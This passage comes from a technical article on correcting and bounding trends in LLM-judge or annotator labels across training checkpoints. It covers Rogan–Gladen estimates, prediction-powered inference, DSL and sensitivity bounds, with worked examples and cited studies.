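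In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a growing set of this kind to improve a judge for driving and robot navigation. When progress stalls, they add outputs from the latest model and keep the earlier ones so that the judge does not get worse at old cases. They choose outputs on which the judge's scores are uncertain, inconsistent or especially important. This is a sensible way to improve a judge, but error rates on these outputs would not represent error rates on ordinary ones. An audit could include the difficult cases as a separate group if researchers know how many traces the group represents.

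Zhou and colleagues also let human experts revise their scores after seeing the judge's explanations. This can correct the experts' mistakes, but it can also pull their scores towards the judge's. An audit is safer if it keeps the original independent labels and reports how many changed.

New traces often reveal gaps in the written definition too. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, revised their rules for inferring a speaker's characteristics from short texts in 11 languages. Under the new rules, for example, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer implied that the speaker was vegetarian. Agreement (kappa) between the old and new labels for a speaker's gender was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Gao and colleagues had chosen many disputed examples, so these figures exaggerate the disagreement in ordinary text, but they still show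 that a revised rule can change labels much more in one group than in another. If researchers revise a definition partway through a training run, they need to relabel the earlier checkpoints under the new rule before comparing them with later ones.

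## Correcting and bounding a trend

Researchers who have audited their annotator can use its estimated error rates to correct the plotted trend. If they have too few human labels to do that, they can still calculate how much the error rates would have to change across checkpoints to explain the trend.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

Rearranging the equation for the flagged rate, p = f + Jθ, gives the true rate:

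θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Subtracting f removes the flags that the annotator would raise even if no trace contained the behaviour. Dividing by r − f, which is Youden's J, undoes the flattening of the curve.

In the false-rise example, the flagged rate rose from 7.8% to 16.2% while the true rate stayed at 10%. With each checkpoint's own error rates, the formula gives 0.058 / 0.58 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.082 / 0.82 for the later one, and both equal 10%. In the hidden-rise example, the formula recovers the true increase from 10% to 20%.

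Those calculations use exact error rates. In practice researchers have only estimates, and dividing by J magnifies any mistake. A one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a 1.25-point error in the estimated true rate when J is 0.8, and a 10-point error when J is 0.1. The estimate can even be negative or above 100%, in which case researchers usually replace it with 0% or 100%.

In their work on reporting judge evaluations, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate:

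Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of traces that only the annotator labels, m₀ is the number of calibration traces without the behaviour, and m₁ is the number with it. Running the annotator on more traces easily shrinks the first term, but only more human labels can shrink the other two.

Suppose the annotator labels 1,000 traces at the earlier checkpoint of the false-rise example. People label another 200, chosen at random, and find the behaviour in 20. The Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. The share of the 200 human-labelled traces that show the behaviour has a standard error of only 2.1 points, so the researchers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the annotator.

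With real judges too, a corrected estimate may be no better than one from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues measured how well seven language models predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Even with unlimited judge labels, none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the same number of human labels used directly. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. In simulations for *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a test that used the judge's error rates beat a test on human labels alone only when the judge had high recall and a low false-positive rate.

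### Correcting with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the division by J. People label a random sample of a checkpoint's traces. Researchers subtract the human rate in that sample from the annotator's rate, then subtract the difference from the flagged rate in the full set. Suppose the annotator flags 16.2% of 1,000 traces. In a random sample of 200, it flags 32 and people find 20 real cases. The difference is 6 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 10.2%.

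The sample is random, so the annotator makes the same mix of mistakes in it, on average, as in the full set. A poor annotator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, and researchers don't need to know the annotator's recall.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

θ = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the full set − flagged rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the annotator. Researchers choose the value that minimises the variance, so an uninformative annotator gets little weight. In the example, the best value is about 0.45, which gives an estimate of 10% + 0.45 × 0.2%, or 10.1%.

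*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies these formulas to the false-rise example, again with 1,000 traces labelled by the annotator alone and 200 labelled by both the annotator and people.

| Standard error, percentage points | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 | 2.1 |
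| Rogan–Gladen | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| PPI | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| PPI++ | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With PPI++, the 95% interval for the change between the two checkpoints extends about 4.7 points either side of the estimate. Because the true change is zero, researchers could typically rule out a rise as large as the 8.4 points in the plot, but not a small rise.

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the annotator is imperfect but better than chance and both methods use the same random calibration sample. Rogan–Gladen uses only the error rates from that sample and discards its direct evidence about how common the behaviour is. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with recall and specificity both at 60% (J = 0.2), Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

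Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They kept 10% of the votes as human labels and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Even 27 points is too wide to detect most changes between checkpoints, so 40 or 50 human labels are too few with either method.

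### Sampling some traces more heavily

PPI needs a simple random sample, which is wasteful when a behaviour is rare. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) allows researchers to sample some traces more heavily than others, as long as they know each trace's chance of selection. It gives every trace a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

- g is the predicted probability that people would find the behaviour, based on the annotator's label and any other known features of the trace.
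- R is 1 if people labelled the trace and 0 if they did not.
- Y is the human label.
- π is the probability that the researchers would select the trace for human labelling.

The corrected rate is the average of one value per trace. For an unlabelled trace, the value is the prediction. For a labelled trace, it is the prediction plus the prediction error (label minus prediction) multiplied by 1/π, where π is the trace's probability of being chosen for labelling. Multiplying by 1/π makes the labelled trace also represent similar traces that nobody read. The corrected rate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because the researchers set π themselves.

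The worked audit in the previous section contains the data for this correction. If g is the annotator's label, the 100 flagged traces contribute 70, because people rejected 30 of them. Each of the 3 real cases found in the sample of unflagged traces counts nine times, which adds 27. The corrected rate is 97 in 1,000, or 9.7%, the same as the audit's estimate.

Kostikova and colleagues tested DSL on a trend over time, using passages about migrants from German parliamentary debates. People had labelled 2,184 passages from 14 decades as expressing solidarity, anti-solidarity, both or neither, and had sorted the first two into eight more detailed types. The researchers hid about 80% of these labels, leaving roughly 31 per decade. They combined the remaining labels with those of three language models to estimate each decade's rates, and compared the result with the trend from all the human labels.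 They repeated this 300 times with different samples.

| | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, DSL | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad labels | 7.7 points | 4.2 points | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Detailed types | 8.6 points | 4.0 points | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square difference from the human rates. For the broad labels, the uncorrected trend had roughly the right shape, and DSL mainly corrected its level. For the detailed types, DSL also improved the shape. The models had overestimated solidarity based on shared belonging and underestimated solidarity based on compassion, and DSL removed much of that imbalance.

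DSL worked less well for rare labels. For one type of solidarity, which made up only 1.9% of the passages, DSL raised the average correlation with the human trend from 0.04 to 0.56. The standard deviation across the 300 repeats was 0.20, so a single study could do much better or worse. For passages that expressed both attitudes, the uncorrected trend was already good, and DSL slightly increased the error from 2.4 to 2.9 points.

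Kostikova and colleagues' comparison did not include a trend based only on the retained human labels, so it is unclear how much the models' labels contributed. They probably helped, because 31 yes-or-no human labels alone would give a standard error of about 8 percentage points for a label that applies to 30% of passages.

### Assumptions and labelling costs

| Method | Main assumption | Human labels |
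|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen with one calibration set | Recall and the false-positive rate are the same at every checkpoint | One set for the whole run, plus some labels from each checkpoint to test the assumption |
| Rogan–Gladen with separate sets | Calibration traces are typical of that checkpoint's traces with and without the behaviour | A new set per checkpoint, with enough real cases to estimate recall |
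| PPI and PPI++ | The human-labelled traces are a random sample from that checkpoint | A new random sample per checkpoint |
| DSL | Every trace has a known, non-zero chance of selection | A new sample per checkpoint, which can include more flagged or doubtful traces |

If each correction uses 200 human-labelled traces, a study of 20 checkpoints needs 4,000 to correct each checkpoint separately, but only 200 for one shared correction. DSL can share its predictor across checkpoints, as Kostikova and colleagues shared one across decades. But if a checkpoint has no human labels, its predictions remain uncorrected.

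### Reusing one calibration set

Lee and colleagues justify reuse on the condition that the annotator's labels depend only on whether the behaviour is present. Recall and the false-positive rate then stay the same however common the behaviour becomes. In a simulation, they varied the true rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75% and kept it at 50% in the test set. Of the five estimates they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

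PPI cannot safely reuse a sample even under this condition. In the earlier example of constant error, the annotator flagged 23% of traces when the true rate was 20%, so PPI would subtract 3 points. When the true rate was 40%, the annotator flagged 36%, so the right correction is to add 4 points. Reusing the first correction would give 33%.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a response's length or style, or the type of prompt, may affect a judge and violate their condition. Training often changes length and style, so the condition is especially doubtful for checkpoints.

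In the false-rise example, reusing the earlier checkpoint's error rates makes the problem worse. The later estimate becomes (0.162 − 0.02) / 0.58, or 24.5%, so the "corrected" plot shows verification rising from 10% to 24.5% when it did not change. This false rise is 14.5 points, compared with 8.4 points in the uncorrected plot.

With shared error rates, f cancels out of the difference between two estimates and leaves:

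estimated change = (p₁ − p₀) / J

Applying the same correction to every checkpoint, with a positive J, stretches the plotted trend but doesn't change its direction. It therefore cannot be used to detect a false rise, or a real rise that appears as a flat line.

The resulting bias is the sum of the two error terms in the earlier decomposition, divided by the J of the calibration set:

bias = [θ₁(r₁ − r₀) + (1 − θ₁)(f₁ − f₀)] / J₀

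Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives an equivalent formula for comparing two models and tests its consequences in simulations. The models' true accuracies differed by 5 points, and the judge's J was 0.3 for one of them. The bias from sharing a calibration set grew as J for the other model increased. Once the two values of J differed by 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw judge labels, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with a separate sample for each model kept coverage close to the intended 95%.

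### A correction that strengthened the wrong answer

Fiedler also compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

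On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.094 on Gemma's responses and 0.382 on Qwen's. It accepted 75% of Gemma's correct responses and 99% of Qwen's.

| | Gemma | Qwen | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
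| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate samples | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

The estimates are medians from repeated resampling, so the differences do not exactly match the columns. Gemma was more accurate, but Qwen scored higher on the raw labels. Correcting both models with shared error rates more than doubled Qwen's false lead, and the true difference fell well outside the interval. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but J was so low that the interval was too wide to be useful.

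The PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated Gemma's lead. PPI++ is very nearly unbiased over repeated random samples, so an unlucky split of the questions may partly explain the error. Fiedler advises weakening the conclusion when J is this low, instead of looking for an estimator that gives a more convenient answer.

If Gemma and Qwen were an early and a late checkpoint of one model, the shared correction would show a 33-point improvement in a model that had become slightly worse.

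### Why equal values of J are not enough

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. If two models have the same recall and the same false-positive rate, they must have the same J, so a clear difference in J rules out a shared calibration set. But J can stay the same when recall and the false-positive rate both shift by the same amount.

Suppose recall rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and the false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.15, perhaps because the annotator flags confident prose more readily. J is 0.65 both times. If the true rate stays at 10%, the flagged rate rises from 11.5% to 21.5%. Correcting both flagged rates with the earlier error rates gives estimates of 10% and then 25.4%.

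On Fiedler's engineering questions, Mistral Large wrongly accepted clearly more of Gemma's incorrect responses (36%) than of Qwen's (20%). It also accepted slightly more of Gemma's correct responses (71% compared with 65%), which partly offset the gap in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but it was 9.3 points under the raw labels and 20.8 after the shared correction.

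Researchers should therefore compare recall and the false-positive rate separately.

As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group, and then combining the results. This would handle a change in the proportion of long traces without a new calibration set for every checkpoint. It still assumes that error rates within each group stay the same. If traces from later checkpoints are longer and more confident in tone, grouping by length would leave the effect of tone uncorrected.

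### How much error would explain the trend?

Many published plots have no usable calibration set, but readers can still bound how much annotation error could have contributed to the trend. If the true rate stayed constant while the flagged rate grew by a factor of R, then recall or the false-positive rate must have grown by at least a factor of R.

To prove this, suppose that both error rates grew by less than R, so that r₁ < Rr₀ and f₁ < Rf₀. With a constant true rate θ:

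p₁ = θr₁ + (1 − θ)f₁ < R[θr₀ + (1 − θ)f₀] = Rp₀

The flagged rate would then also have grown by less than R, which contradicts the starting point. The rule is a case of the mediant inequality, by which (a + c)/(b + d) lies between a/b and c/d for positive numbers. Leppälä (2023) uses the same inequality in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* to work out how strong a hidden third factor must be to explain an association.

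VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove a more general result that allows the true rate to change. Let M be the larger of r₁/r₀ and f₁/f₀. If the true rate did not fall, it grew by a factor of at least R/M. The argument has two steps:

1. The later error rates are at most M times the earlier ones. The later flagged rate is therefore at most M times what the annotator would have flagged on the later traces with its earlier error rates.
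2. With constant error rates, a flagged rate cannot grow by a larger factor than the true rate, because false positives dilute the increase. So the flagged rate grew by at most M times the growth in the true rate.

In the running example, R is 16.2 / 7.8, or about 2.08. A researcher confident that neither error rate grew by more than half could conclude that the true rate grew by a factor of at least 2.08 / 1.5, or 1.38. If J was positive at the earlier checkpoint, this also rules out a fall in the true rate.

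In this example, however, that confidence would be misplaced, because the false-positive rate quadrupled. Small error rates can easily multiply, so a rise of only two percentage points, from 1% to 3%, allows a threefold false trend. The three- to fourfold rises reported for DeepSeek-Math-7B could be entirely false only if one of the error rates had at least tripled, as the false-positive rate did for longer responses in the earlier calculation.

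The rule holds for any true rate, so it is often too lenient. Knowing the starting point gives a more demanding test. Suppose an audit of the earlier checkpoint found a true rate of 10%, a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, and that the true rate then stayed the same:

- A change in recall alone would need a later recall of (0.162 − 0.018) / 0.1 = 1.44, which is impossible.
- A change in the false-positive rate alone would need a later rate of (0.162 − 0.06) / 0.9 = 11.3%.

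The ratio rule requires the false-positive rate to reach only 4.2%, whereas the second calculation requires 11.3%. Smaller changes in both error rates can also explain the rise, as they did in the original example. An audit of just the earlier checkpoint can therefore show that missed cases were not the whole explanation, and researchers would then look for false positives at the later one.

Sampling noise weakens these conclusions a little. If each flagged rate comes from 1,000 independent traces, the 95% interval for R runs from about 1.6 to 2.7. Cautious researchers can apply the rule to the lower end of that interval.

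### Bounds from a range of error rates

Researchers may be able to give only a plausible range for each error rate. Suppose recall (r) lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and the false-positive rate (f) between 0.02 and 0.08, and both can vary between checkpoints within those ranges. For a flagged rate below recall, the Rogan–Gladen estimate falls when either r or f rises. The highest possible true rate therefore comes from r = 0.6 and f = 0.02, and the lowest from r = 0.9 and f = 0.08.

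| | Flagged rate | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 7.8% | 0% | 0.058 / 0.58 = 10% |
| Later checkpoint | 16.2% | 0.082 / 0.82 = 10% | 0.142 / 0.58 = 24.5% |

The lowest value for the earlier checkpoint is slightly negative, so it is rounded up to zero. The two ranges meet only at 10%, so the true rate could have stayed the same only if it was 10% at both checkpoints. That would require both error rates to rise from the bottom of their ranges to the top, as they did in the false-rise example. At the other extreme, the true rate could have risen by 24.5 points.

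If each error rate were unknown but the same at both checkpoints, the true rise would be between about 9.5 and 16 points. No change is therefore possible only if the error rates differ between checkpoints.

This calculation also shows where extra labels would help. If an audit lowered the upper limit on the false-positive rate from 8% to 7%, the later true rate would be at least 11.1%, and the ranges would no longer overlap. Tightening the limit on recall would also help, but the false-positive rate is usually easier to measure for a rare behaviour, because most traces lack it.

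The ranges do not include sampling error. With 1,000 traces per checkpoint, using the ends of the 95% intervals for the flagged rates widens the ranges to 0–12.9% and 7.2–28.4%. The ranges then overlap, so even a small fall is possible.

### Building the limits into the estimate

A few human labels can be combined with limits on the annotator's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained maximum likelihood. It finds the true rate, recall and false-positive rate that best fit both the human labels and the annotator's labels, while keeping the annotator's error rates within set ranges. These limits prevent a handful of unusual human labels from producing an implausible recall estimate.

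Shen and colleagues take the ranges from the human labels, normally as 75% credible intervals. For example, if a judge flagged 12 of 20 real cases, the method would keep recall between about 0.47 and 0.71. The range narrows with more labels.

The improvement was modest in their main version, which had a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. Another version grouped responses by the judge's confidence and used separate error rates for each group. Its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. These reductions mean that the typical size of an error fell by at most about 5% and 16%, respectively. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce.

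The drawback is possible bias. Shen and colleagues found that, with fixed error rates, a wrong value caused an error that did not disappear as the number of traces grew. As in the earlier decomposition, when the behaviour is rare, a mistake in the false-positive rate matters far more than an equal mistake in recall.

Applying limits from an early checkpoint to a late one would therefore bring back the problem of shared calibration, unless the limits were wide enough to include the later error rates. To set limits for the whole run, researchers could combine audits from several checkpoints and widen the range to allow for unaudited checkpoints.

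At a checkpoint with no human labels, the constrained method cannot determine which true rate inside the bounds is correct. The annotator's labels determine only the flagged rate, and every combination of θ, r and f that produces that rate fits them equally well. The software may still return a single number, but that number depends on where its search started. Researchers should plot the full range of possible true rates for such a checkpoint.
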